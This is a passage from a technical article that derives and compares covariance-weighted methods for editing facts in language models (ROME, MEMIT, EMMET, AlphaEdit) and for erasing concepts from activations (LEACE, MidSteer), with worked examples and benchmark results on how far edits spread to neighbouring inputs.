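Setting v* = 0 erases the concept, and other values of v* produce other changes. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, derived two of these without reference to ROME. Their LEACE-Switch reverses the sign of the covariance with the label, which corresponds to v* = −k*. Their main method, MidSteer, turns one concept into another. For a single pair of concepts its matrix is

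I + (c₂ − c₁)(C⁻¹c₁)ᵀ/(c₁ᵀC⁻¹c₁)

where c₁ and c₂ are the covariance vectors of the old and new concepts. This is ROME's formula again with W = I, k* = c₁ and v* = c₂.

Gaintseva and colleagues also show that a common steering method for erasure is optimal if the activations have mean zero and covariance I. The method scales the mean difference to a unit vector s and subtracts from each activation its component along s. In this case C⁻¹k* = k*, so the covariance has no effect and the formula reduces to I − ssᵀ. Subtracting twice the component gives a reflection, which is LEACE-Switch under the same assumptions.

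Their experiments compare this reflection with LEACE-Switch in real models, where the covariance is not the identity. They made SDXL, an image generator, draw motorcycles instead of horses, and used FID, a standard distance between sets of images, to measure how much the images for unrelated prompts changed. Compared with the reflection, LEACE-Switch, which uses the covariance, reduced this change from 42.7 to 25.2 for cows, from 28.6 to 20.8 for dogs and from 18.9 to 12.6 for pigs, but increased it from 24.6 to 28.2 for legislators. Both methods also turned motorcycles into horses, as a change of sign implies, while MidSteer left motorcycles nearly intact.

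Belrose and colleagues report a similar comparison in language models. They erased all linear information about parts of speech from the input to every transformer block, using either LEACE or SAL, an earlier orthogonal projection that ignores correlations between features. The table shows prediction loss in bits per byte.

| Model | Unedited | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
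| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Both methods remove the same linear information, so the extra loss under SAL comes from damage to other information. This is more direct evidence for covariance weighting than Bau and colleagues' image experiments, which didn't include the unweighted direction. The test is imperfect because SAL also lacks LEACE's bias term, and because the comparison concerns activations rather than factual edits.

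At certain layers in some models, LEACE made activations grow until the network's outputs were no longer valid numbers, which never happened with SAL. LEACE's projection is oblique, so it can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection can't do. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by mixing LEACE's matrix with the orthogonal projection matrix until the total variance was no larger than before erasure. The mixture still erases the concept, because the constraint is linear and both matrices satisfy it. As with the weight edits, the change that disturbs typical vectors least can have larger entries, and so affect unusual vectors more.

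### When the measure of output change cancels

Belrose and colleagues prove that the LEACE eraser P minimises the ordinary squared distance and, more generally, every cost of the form E[(Px − x)ᵀM(Px − x)], where M is any positive semi-definite matrix. Their proof uses coordinates that make M diagonal, so that the cost is a sum with one term for each output coordinate. Each row of P affects only one term and has its own constraint, so multiplying that term by a weight can't change which row is best.

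This is the result that Kwon and colleagues prove for weight edits with the cost tr(GΔCΔᵀ), where G plays the part of M. When G comes from K-FAC, this cost approximates how much the model's predictions change. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of the predicted token with respect to the layer's output. A weight change Δ then changes this log-probability by about gᵀΔk. If the tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions, half the average of the square approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. K-FAC splits that average into two parts:

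E[(gᵀΔk)²] = E[tr(ggᵀΔkkᵀΔᵀ)] ≈ tr(GΔCΔᵀ), where G = E[ggᵀ]

The approximation treats the gradients as unrelated to the keys. It also ignores interactions between changes at different tokens.

If gradients and keys are related, the output side no longer cancels. For a rank-one change ruᵀ, the average before the approximation is

uᵀE[(g·r)²kkᵀ]u

The matrix in the middle is a key covariance that gives more weight to tokens where predictions are more sensitive to a change along r. The best u would then depend on r, whereas ROME uses the same u whatever the new answer is.

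G can also matter if the edit need not produce r exactly. Suppose an editor minimises the error at k* plus a penalty for disturbance:

|Δk* − r|² + λ tr(GΔCΔᵀ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = (qI + λG)⁻¹r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The edit still uses the direction C⁻¹k*, but the change it makes to the output now depends on G. Along an output direction in which G has eigenvalue γ, the edit produces a fraction q/(q + λγ) of the requested change. If λ = q, a direction with γ = 1 receives half of the change and a direction with γ = 9 receives a tenth. The edit therefore falls furthest short in the output directions that matter most to the predictions. As λ shrinks or q grows, the edit approaches the exact solution, which doesn't depend on G.

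MEMIT also accepts some error at the edited keys, but Kwon and colleagues note that its formula contains no G. G is absent because MEMIT measures the error and the disturbance in the same way. If the error term above also used G, every term in the derivative would contain a factor of G, which would cancel if G were invertible.

Finally, G matters if it helps to choose v*. Suppose that the model will answer "Paris" as long as some readout w of the layer's output rises by s, and that any r with w·r = s will do. For a given r, the lowest possible cost is rᵀGr/q, and the best r is

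r = sG⁻¹w/(wᵀG⁻¹w)

If G is the inverse covariance of the layer's outputs, the full weight change is ruᵀ, where r is the Mahalanobis-minimal change to an activation and u solves the dual problem. ROME instead finds r by gradient descent on the model's predictions, so the sensitivity of those predictions affects r but not u.

### Centred and uncentred statistics

LEACE subtracts the mean before computing the covariance, whereas ROME computes C without subtracting it. This is because LEACE also changes a bias, a constant vector added to every output, while ROME changes only W.

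Changing a bias is equivalent to changing a matrix that receives an extra input, always equal to 1. We can therefore append a 1 to every key and use the same derivation. The second-moment matrix of the longer keys has C in one corner, the mean key μ along two edges and 1 in the opposite corner. Inverting this matrix gives a new value for the squared length of the edited key:

1 + (k* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(k* − μ), where Σ = C − μμᵀ

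The second term is the squared Mahalanobis distance between k* and the distribution of ordinary keys, now measured from their mean. If D is this distance, the smallest expected disturbance is |r|²/(1 + D²), and a key k receives r multiplied by

(1 + (k* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(k − μ))/(1 + D²)

A bias helps if k* is close to the other keys relative to their size but far from them relative to their spread. Suppose a layer has one neuron, whose activation on ordinary text is equally often 9 or 11, and the edited key is 13. The mean activation is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, so D is 3. Without a bias, the neuron's weight must change by r/13, which also changes the output at ordinary keys by most of r, and the expected disturbance is 0.60|r|². With a bias, the expected disturbance is only 0.10|r|², because the change in the bias cancels most of the weight change's effect on ordinary keys.

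In a wide layer, the benefit is usually much smaller. The average of q over ordinary keys is d, the number of neurons, and the average of 1 + D² is d + 1. For GPT-2 XL, these averages are 6,400 and 6,401. The benefit could be larger for an individual key, particularly one far from the ordinary keys along the direction that the bias would offset, but for a typical key, allowing the bias to change would barely reduce the disruption from a ROME edit.

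The formula for LEACE has no added 1, because its k* is a vector of covariances. A constant has zero covariance with any label, so we append 0 to k*, and the squared length becomes k*ᵀΣ⁻¹k*. The bias can't help erase the concept, so it only keeps the average activation unchanged. Belrose and colleagues prove that the bias that does this is the best one. Gaintseva and colleagues show the step explicitly for LEACE-Switch, where substituting the best bias into the optimality conditions removes μμᵀ and leaves the centred covariance.

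### Where the analogy stops

The activation edit changes one vector, and its cost measures how unusual the change is compared with the normal variation among activations. ROME's cost measures how much the edit changes the layer's outputs for all other keys. It doesn't measure whether v* resembles the layer's usual outputs, so an edit can barely change the layer's outputs on ordinary text and still produce an extreme output for the Space Needle.

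The formula uᵀCu gives the exact mean squared output on ordinary text, whatever the distribution of the keys. Mahalanobis length is a less reliable guide to whether an activation is plausible, because it uses only the mean and covariance. If activations formed two separate clusters, the point halfway between them could be at distance zero from the mean even though no real activation was near it.

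LEACE uses the same algebra as ROME for a different purpose. Its k* summarises how activations vary with a label across a dataset, and may not resemble any activation that occurs. Erasure is meant to change ordinary activations, though no more than necessary, whereas ROME is meant to change the output at one key, and any effect on ordinary text is a side effect.

Unlike a weight edit, a steering method can also adjust its strength for each activation. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) sets the strength separately at every token, using the largest value that keeps the activation within the target distribution as measured by Mahalanobis distance. A weight edit can't apply such a limit because it always adds r(u·k), so a key with twice the component along u receives twice the change. The edit also remains in place until someone reverses it.

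This difference disappears when steering applies the same linear map at every token. Gaintseva and colleagues multiply the map into the preceding weight matrix, which makes the change permanent and adds no computation when the model runs. LEACE can be made permanent in the same way, by replacing W with PW. But PW is only one of the matrices that remove the concept from the output of W. ROME's formula, applied to the keys with the covariance between keys and label as k* and zero as v*, gives the one that changes the output least. It can change the output less than PW does because the keys may contain information that W discards.

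## How is the covariance used when many facts are written at once?

ROME solves for one fact at a time. One could run it once for each of thousands of facts, but *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found that in GPT-J this worked well for about ten facts and was already failing at 32. The paper's method, MEMIT, solves for all the facts together. Two later methods, EMMET and AlphaEdit, also rely on the key covariance C but differ from MEMIT in how strictly they enforce the new facts and protect the old outputs.

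### MEMIT's two-term objective

Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys of the edited facts, and let the columns of R be their residuals. A weight change Δ changes the outputs at these keys by ΔK, which should be as close as possible to R. MEMIT minimises

|ΔK − R|² + λ tr(ΔCΔᵀ)

The first term is the squared error summed over all the new facts. The second is the expected disturbance multiplied by a positive number λ. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

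(ΔK − R)Kᵀ + λΔC = 0, and therefore Δ = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

λ is the exchange rate between writing new facts and preserving old outputs. MEMIT accepts one more unit of squared error on the new facts if this lowers the expected disturbance by more than 1/λ. Meng and colleagues derive the formula from the least-squares view of W, in which λC stands for the sum of kkᵀ over all the keys that the layer already stores. On that view, setting λ to 15,000 gives ordinary text the weight of 15,000 stored keys.

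With a single fact, the update becomes

Δ = r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ/(λ + q)

This is the penalised edit from the previous section with G equal to the identity, so it keeps ROME's direction but writes only a fraction q/(λ + q) of the residual, where q is the squared Mahalanobis length of the edited key. The fraction depends only on how large λ is relative to q.

Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The average q over ordinary keys equals the number of neurons in the layer, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. A key with this average q would therefore receive only 52 per cent of its residual from one MEMIT update, though the keys of rare subjects may have a much larger q and receive more. As Meng and colleagues raised λ, specificity and fluency rose steadily, while efficacy and generalisation fell. The combined score, the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation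 and specificity, peaked at a λ of around 10,000.

### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first uses gradient descent to find a hidden state z at the last of these layers that makes the model give the new answer. In GPT-J, the change from the original hidden state h can be at most three quarters as long as h, which limits the residuals.

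MEMIT then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 receives a sixth of the gap z − h as its residual, layer 4 receives a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on until layer 8 receives all of what remains. If every layer wrote its residual exactly, each would contribute a sixth of the original gap.

The editor has to run the model again after changing each layer. Changing layer 3, for example, alters the hidden states that enter layer 4 and therefore the subject's key there, so an update computed for the old key would no longer match. The new run also shows how much of the gap remains, which lets later layers make up for any shortfall in earlier ones. If each layer wrote 52 per cent of the residual assigned to it, and these changes reached layer 8 unaltered, the six layers together would close about 79 per cent of the gap.

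Spreading an edit across six layers can also reduce the mean-square disturbance to ordinary tokens, because this disturbance grows with the square of the residual. A layer that writes a sixth of the change causes a thirty-sixth of the disturbance, so the six layers together cause a sixth of what a single-layer edit would, if their effects are uncorrelated across ordinary tokens. But if the same ordinary tokens overlap with the edit at every layer, the effects add up and most of this benefit disappears.

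In Meng and colleagues' tests, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* found that MEMIT could still write batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 256 in Llama-2-7B and 4,096 in GPT-J when it edited only one layer. For larger batches, editing several layers worked better in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2-7B. Dividing the change evenly among the layers is probably not the best choice, since *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent papers that found it suboptimal.

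### Writing every fact exactly

The same framework paper introduced EMMET, which extends ROME's exact constraint to a batch. It minimises tr(ΔCΔᵀ) subject to ΔK = R. With one Lagrange multiplier vector per fact, collected as the columns of a matrix Λ, the condition for a minimum is

ΔC = ΛKᵀ, and therefore Δ = ΛKᵀC⁻¹

Multiplying by K and using the constraint gives Λ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹, so the update is

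Δ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

For one fact, K is the single column k*, so KᵀC⁻¹K is the number q and the formula reduces to ROME's r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ/q.

With several facts, KᵀC⁻¹K is a square matrix with one row and one column per fact. Its diagonal contains each key's q, and its other entries measure how much pairs of keys overlap after whitening. Substituting the update into the objective gives the expected disturbance:

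tr(R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹Rᵀ)

If the keys do not overlap, the expected disturbance is the sum of |r|²/q over the facts, so it grows in proportion to the size of the batch. For 10,000 facts in one layer of GPT-J, each with the average q of 16,384 and a residual of length |r|, the expected disturbance is 0.61|r|². The output at a typical ordinary token then changes by 0.78|r|, compared with |r| at the edited keys. Using the covariance can make one edit nearly harmless, but even the best exact solution is disruptive when a single layer stores a batch this large. MEMIT avoids some of this disturbance by writing only part of each residual and by using several layers.

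### When two keys nearly coincide

Exact constraints become expensive when two edited keys are nearly parallel under C⁻¹, meaning that they point in almost the same direction after whitening. Suppose two keys have the same q, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them after whitening. The expected disturbance is

(|r₁|² + |r₂|² − 2ρ r₁·r₂)/(q(1 − ρ²))

If both facts need the same residual, a large ρ helps, because one change serves both and its squared size, weighted by the covariance, is little more than for a single fact. But if the residuals are perpendicular and equally long, a ρ of 0.99 makes this squared size about 50 times as large as for two facts whose keys do not overlap. The layer has to give very different outputs for almost identical inputs, so it needs large weights along the small difference between them.

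Two keys can have this problem even when the ordinary angle between them is large. In the earlier example with C = diag(4, 0.25), whitening halves the first entry of each key and doubles the second. The perpendicular keys (1, 1) and (−1, 1) become (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, 2), which have a cosine of 0.88.

In such a conflict, MEMIT writes mostly what the two facts have in common. If λ equals q and ρ is 0.99, it writes 67 per cent of the average of the two residuals but only 1 per cent of their difference. Both subjects therefore receive almost the same output, which may produce neither answer.

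The extreme case is a batch with two facts about the same subject. The Space Needle's key is the same whether the edit concerns its location or its architect, so ρ is 1. KᵀC⁻¹K then has no inverse, and EMMET's constraints cannot both be met unless the residuals are equal. MEMIT still has a solution, but it writes a fraction of the average residual. Meng and colleagues exclude a pair of edits only if they give different answers for the same subject and relation, so their filter does not remove this kind of conflict.

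*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* suggests removing facts whose keys are linearly dependent. The paper also reports that KᵀC⁻¹K is often ill-conditioned, which means that its largest eigenvalue is far larger than its smallest and that small numerical errors can grow when a computer inverts it. EMMET therefore adds 0.1 to each diagonal entry before inverting. This makes the constraints approximate, and it also makes EMMET a version of MEMIT, because of an identity that holds for any positive λ:

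RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K + λI)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

The left side is MEMIT's update, and the right side is EMMET's update with λ added to the diagonal. Liu and colleagues use the same identity to rewrite EMMET in MEMIT's form.

This helps explain why EMMET and MEMIT reached the same peak performance in the framework paper, and why EMMET needed a larger preservation weight to do so. The paper attributes the larger weight to EMMET's stricter constraint, but if the constraint were exact, the weight multiplying C would cancel out of EMMET's formula. With 0.1 added to the diagonal, EMMET with a preservation weight of w gives the same update as MEMIT with λ = 0.1w, so EMMET should need ten times MEMIT's weight. The paper also suggests that exactness brings no benefit because each key is only an average over several contexts. That may be true, but the experiments can't show it because they didn't test an exact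 version of EMMET.

### Editing only in directions that ordinary keys hardly use

MEMIT and EMMET both allow some disturbance in every direction. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, instead rule out any change along the directions that ordinary keys use most. Their method, also called AlphaEdit, computes C's principal directions and the eigenvalue for each, which is the mean squared component of ordinary keys along it. It drops every direction whose eigenvalue is above a threshold and edits only in the rest. If P is the matrix that projects a key onto the remaining directions, the update for a batch is

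Δ = RKᵀP(KKᵀP + μI)⁻¹

where the number μ penalises large weight changes. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, give the formula with μ = 1 and an additional term for facts from earlier edits.

For one fact, as μ approaches zero, this is a rank-one edit with

u = Pk*/|Pk*|²

This is the Euclidean choice of u applied to the projected key. In the example with C = diag(4, 0.25) and k* = (1, 1), any threshold between 0.25 and 4 removes the first direction and keeps the second. So Pk* = (0, 1), u = (0, 1), and the expected disturbance is 0.25|r|². It is slightly lower for ROME's edit, at 0.235|r|², and higher for the Euclidean edit without the projection, at 1.06|r|². AlphaEdit can't have a lower expected disturbance than ROME for a fact that both write exactly, since ROME's is the minimum. Its advantage here is that the edit doesn't change the layer's output for an ordinary key lying along the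 first direction.

Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves the model's outputs for preserved knowledge unchanged. This result requires the preserved keys to have no component along the remaining directions, which then form a null space. But C normally has full rank when the sample contains many more keys than the layer has neurons, and a full-rank C has no exact null space. Every direction then carries some ordinary activity, and the threshold determines how much of it is left unprotected.

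If the threshold is τ, the expected disturbance of an exact edit is at most

τ|r|²/|Pk*|²

Lowering τ protects more directions but shortens Pk*, so the weights along the remaining directions must change more. In the example, a threshold below 0.25 would leave no direction to edit, and a threshold above 4 would protect nothing and give the Euclidean edit. The threshold also limits batch size. If m directions remain, an edit can write at most m facts exactly, unless their residuals are compatible. Because τ is an absolute number, its effect depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation would multiply all the eigenvalues by four.

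SUIT builds on AlphaEdit and also removes part of the edited key. Park and colleagues collect the keys of 10,000 subjects, find the leading directions that these keys share, and subtract the edited key's components along them. They set the cut-off for these directions as a share of the keys' total squared length, so it does not depend on the scale of the activations. They report much higher specificity than with AlphaEdit in Llama-3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5.

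### Three settings of one objective

Liu and colleagues put the three methods into one objective with two weights:

λ₁|ΔK − R|² + λ₂ tr(ΔCΔᵀ)

Only the ratio λ₂/λ₁ matters, and it serves as λ in MEMIT. As λ₁ grows without limit, λ approaches zero. MEMIT's update then becomes EMMET's exact update, or ROME's for a single fact, by the identity that links the MEMIT and EMMET updates.

As λ₂ grows without limit, the update can no longer change the layer's output for the preserved keys. If C has full rank, the update must then be zero. To obtain AlphaEdit, we first have to set every eigenvalue of C below the threshold to zero. The objective then penalises changes only along the protected directions, and in the limit it forbids them. Liu and colleagues derive this limit for preserved keys that leave a null space, and add μI to keep the inversion stable.

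The table applies the three settings to the example with two neurons. For MEMIT, λ equals q, which is 4.25.

| Method | Weight on preservation | Direction added to W, in units of r | Share of r written at the edited key | Expected disturbance, relative to the squared length of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME or EMMET | approaches zero | (0.059, 0.941) | 1 | 0.235 |
| MEMIT | 4.25 | (0.029, 0.471) | 0.5 | 0.059 |
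| AlphaEdit, with μ near zero | unlimited on the first neuron, zero on the second | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 |

AlphaEdit's update can also be written as

Δ = R(KᵀPK + μI)⁻¹KᵀP

which is MEMIT's update with P in place of C⁻¹ and μ in place of λ. C⁻¹ divides a key's component along each principal direction by the eigenvalue, so it reduces the edit gradually as ordinary activity increases. P keeps the component whole or removes it. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction just below the threshold in the same way as one that ordinary keys almost never use, whereas MEMIT and EMMET strongly prefer the second.

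### Results with thousands of facts

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT by writing 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J and GPT-NeoX:

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
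| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

MEMIT wrote nearly all the facts, but the neighbourhood score, which tests facts about similar subjects, fell by about 10 points in both models. The drop was much smaller on zsRE, which tests specificity on randomly chosen unrelated facts. There, 10,000 edits lowered GPT-J's specificity from 27.0 to 26.6.

The framework paper compared EMMET with MEMIT on CounterFact and zsRE in batches of up to 10,000 facts. The two methods performed almost identically in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In Llama-2-7B, MEMIT did slightly better with one edited layer, and EMMET did slightly better with several. For single facts, where EMMET is the same as ROME, both methods reached an efficacy of 100 in one layer of GPT-J, and their neighbourhood scores were 81.9 for ROME and 82.1 for MEMIT. In Llama-2-7B, ROME scored 100 on efficacy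 and 80.8 on neighbourhood, while MEMIT scored 99.6 and 82.8. The Llama figures are consistent with MEMIT's softer constraint, which writes less of each residual and so disturbs neighbours less.

The largest batches also show that exactness can't be the main reason edits succeed. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so it can't satisfy 10,000 independent constraints exactly. Efficacy requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, which an approximate output can achieve.

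Batch editing still works in newer models. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports the CounterFact results below, using a procedure that receives facts one at a time but is designed to reproduce the batch solution. The paper's measures are stricter than those of Meng and colleagues. An edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top prediction, and locality counts the unrelated prompts on which the original answer is the top prediction.

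| Model | Objective | Facts | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MEMIT | 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | MEMIT | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 6,000 | 96.4 | 69.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 |

The low locality scores do not by themselves show heavy damage, because a score based on what the model generates also depends on whether it knew the neighbouring facts before the edit, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* points out. Liu and colleagues' results for SERAC, which stores edits outside the model, provide a rough baseline. In the Llama model, SERAC failed to make any of the 10,000 edits and had a locality of 21.6, only 0.8 points above AlphaEdit's. In Qwen3-8B, locality fell by more than a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 facts, so the larger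 batch did cause additional damage there.

For Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of updating several layers in a batch of 10,000 edits. Solving each layer independently gave a success rate of 91.3 and a locality of 8.8. Standard MEMIT, which recomputes keys and residuals after each layer, gave 92.1 and 8.5. Recomputing the keys and residuals therefore made little difference in this model, even though the keys in later layers change.

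## Which other inputs does an edit reach?

A weight edit affects every key that overlaps with k*, and for a single fact the amount is easy to calculate. Applying ROME's update to any key k gives

Δk = r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk/q = αr, where α = k*ᵀC⁻¹k/q

Verma and colleagues call α the *propagation scalar*. It equals 1 at k*, and every other key receives the same vector r multiplied by its own α. If adding r at the Space Needle's key changes the model's answer from Seattle to Paris, a key with an α of 0.3 receives 30 per cent of r, whatever subject it represents.

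A good edit therefore needs α to be near 1 for other ways of referring to the Space Needle and near 0 for other subjects. Changing the new fact doesn't help, because α depends only on the keys and C. (Prompts about the tower's height or architect share its key, so they also have an α near 1.)

### What determines α

Adding αr to the old output Wk, and writing r as v* − Wk*, gives

Wk + αr = W(k − αk*) + αv*

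The edited layer in effect splits k into αk* and a remainder. It maps αk* to αv* and multiplies the remainder by the old weights. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (Tewel, Gal and colleagues, 2023) presents the update in this form for Perfusion, a method that teaches an image generator a new object, such as a particular teddy bear, from a few photographs. Perfusion edits matrices in attention modules instead of MLPs, but the formula for α is the same.

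After whitening, α depends on an angle and two lengths:

α = cos θ √(q_k/q)

θ is the angle between the two whitened keys, and q_k is kᵀC⁻¹k. α can exceed 1 if k is longer than k* after whitening, and it is negative if the whitened keys point in roughly opposite directions.

The effect of an edit on another subject is also asymmetric. Suppose the Louvre's key has a squared Mahalanobis length q of 5,000 and a little-known museum's key has a q of 20,000. The numerator k*ᵀC⁻¹k is the same whichever subject is edited, but the denominator is the edited key's q. The fraction of an edit to the museum that reaches the Louvre is therefore a quarter of the fraction of an edit to the Louvre that reaches the museum.

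The words before the subject also affect α. ROME computes k* by averaging keys from several random prefixes, so α averages exactly 1 over those prefixes. It can be higher or lower for any one prefix, and its average over other contexts can differ from 1.

ROME's search for v* doesn't account for this variation. It substitutes the candidate output directly at the subject's token, as though α were always 1. Tewel and colleagues found that a similar mismatch substantially degraded their images. ROME's search changed the output for one word of the prompt, but the finished edit also changed the outputs for other words. Tewel and colleagues fixed this by also applying the edited layer's formula during training.

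### A guarantee about averages

The mean square of α over ordinary text is

E[α²] = E[(u·k)²] = uᵀCu = 1/q

This is the average that ROME minimises, and C guarantees nothing more about α.

A small average α² does limit how many ordinary tokens can have a large α. If a fraction f of them had |α| ≥ t, they would add at least ft² to the average, so f can't exceed 1/(qt²). In GPT-2 XL, where q averages 6,400, at most one ordinary token in 1,600 could receive half of r or more, and at most one in 64 could receive a tenth or more.

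The same limit barely constrains any particular neighbour. The Louvre's name makes up far less than one token in 1,600, so its α could be 0.5 or even 1 without noticeably affecting the average. The only limit on a single key's α is √(q_k/q), which comes from the formula with the angle. It allows an α of 1 whenever the neighbour's q_k is at least as large as the q of k*.

The example with C = diag(4, 0.25) and k* = (1, 1) shows how an edit can have a low average and still strongly affect a neighbour:

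| Key | α with C | α with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | −0.88 | 0 |
| Root mean square over ordinary keys | 0.49 | 1.03 |

Covariance weighting protects the neighbour (1, 0), which uses only the busy first neuron. But it subtracts most of r from the output for (1, −1), because whitening makes that key nearly opposite to the edited key. The Euclidean edit leaves this output unchanged because the two keys are perpendicular before whitening.

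An editor who knows about a vulnerable neighbour n can protect it by adding the constraint u·n = 0. The lowest possible expected disturbance then rises from |r|²/q to

|r|²/(q(1 − ρ²))

where ρ is the cosine between k* and n after whitening. Protecting (1, −1) in the example raises the expected disturbance from 0.235|r|² to 1.06|r|², because with two neurons the only remaining solution is the Euclidean edit. Most neighbours in a wide layer would be much cheaper to protect. A cosine of 0.3 adds 10 per cent to the disturbance, while a cosine of 0.9 multiplies it by about five. The harder problem is knowing which neighbours to protect.

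### Neighbours in CounterFact

CounterFact's neighbourhood score tests neighbours directly. Meng and colleagues found that ROME lowered it from 78.1 to 75.4 in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0 to 78.9 in GPT-J. They also measured the old answer's average lead in probability over the new one on neighbourhood prompts. This lead fell from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and from 7.3 to 5.2 in GPT-J. The old answer thus lost more than a quarter of its lead in GPT-J, although only about 4 per cent of the prompts switched to favouring the new answer.

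These results from 2022 suggest that most neighbours received only a small part of the edit, but they don't show how much C contributed. The experiments compared ROME with fine-tuning and other editors, but not with a version of ROME that used the identity matrix in place of C. Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change did about as well as ROME on GPT-J's neighbours, with a score of 78.6 and a lead of 6.8 points. It did much worse on generalisation, scoring 47.9 compared with ROME's 99.1.

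The neighbourhood score would probably also miss a negative α. Adding r moves the output from the old answer towards the new one, so subtracting part of r from a neighbour's output should strengthen the old answer, which is correct for that neighbour. The prompt would still count as a success even if the change made the model less accurate on other facts about the neighbour.

ROME's high generalisation scores depend on which part of the prompt CounterFact rewords. Its paraphrases change the sentence but keep the subject's name, so α should be near 1. Changing the name itself would be a harder test.

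### Rewording the subject's name

In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a model's own keys don't allow an edit to be both robust and specific. Let w·r measure how strongly the full edit favours the new answer over the old one. When a prompt's key receives αr, the model switches to the new answer if α(w·r) exceeds the old answer's lead. This should happen for every rewording of the subject and for no other subject. If all the leads are similar, both conditions can hold only if the smallest α among the rewordings is larger than the largest α among the other subjects. If a rewording has an α of 0.3 and another subject has one of 0.4, making r long enough to change the answer for the rewording would also change it for the other subject.

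Yan and colleagues state these conditions using k*ᵀC⁻¹k without dividing by q, so their formula, taken literally, gives qv* instead of v* at the edited key. Replacing k*ᵀC⁻¹k with α corrects this but does not remove the conflict.

They then measured the keys of 100 CounterFact subjects in layer 5 of Llama-2-7B. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate ten rewordings of each name, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". They also tested the effect of shuffling the tokens of each name or putting 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt. They did divide by q in these measurements, so their normalised similarity is α. The table lists α alongside the share of ROME edits that made the new answer the model's top prediction, which was measured on a separate set of 400 facts.

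| Change | α | Success of ROME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100.0 |
| Unrelated text in front | 0.2 to 0.9 | 89.8 |
| Name reworded | mostly below 0.4 | 61.0 |
| Tokens of the name shuffled | mostly below 0.4 | 13.0 |

The edit tends to succeed less often as α falls, but more than half of the reworded names still produced the new answer, even though most of them received less than 40 per cent of r. The r that ROME finds must therefore often be larger than necessary. The excess helps the edit reach rewordings, but it could also switch a neighbour with a moderate α to the new answer. The results for shuffled names are harder to interpret, because it isn't clear that the edit should apply to a string like "ia Sloven", which no longer names Slovenia.

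If a rewording is known in advance, the editor can write the same change at its key too. If two keys have the same q and a cosine of 0.4 after whitening, writing r at both raises the expected disturbance by only 43 per cent compared with writing it at one. The difficulty is listing the rewordings, as it is with neighbours.

Yan and colleagues also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia for unrelated text with keys similar to those of the edited subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a basketball passage ending in "Kobe", and for the BMW Z3 it was a passage ending in "Toyota Celica". The paper reports these similarities without dividing by q, and the score for "Kobe" is 3,899. If Michael Jordan's key had the average q, which is 11,008 in Llama-2-7B, α would be about 0.35; a larger q would make α smaller.

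An α of 0.35 is large for a different player, but it is consistent with a low average disturbance. With a q of 11,008, up to 59,000 of the 80 million tokens could have an α that high. Yan and colleagues conclude from the overlap that an edit to Jordan would inevitably affect Kobe Bryant. They didn't make the edit to test this, and a change of 0.35r might not change any answer. In their own experiments, ROME left 96.1 per cent of related facts intact.

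### Gates and adapters

A linear edit has to give a key with an α of 0.5 half of the change. Tewel and colleagues replaced α with a sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1:

σ((α − β)/τ)

With β = 0.75 and τ = 0.1, the values they used in training, a key with an α of 1 receives 92 per cent of the new output, one with an α of 0.5 receives 8 per cent, and one with an α of 0.3 receives 1 per cent. They introduced this gate because adding several learned objects to one image generator produced visual artefacts, even when the prompt mentioned only one of them. They suspected that the different objects' keys overlapped.

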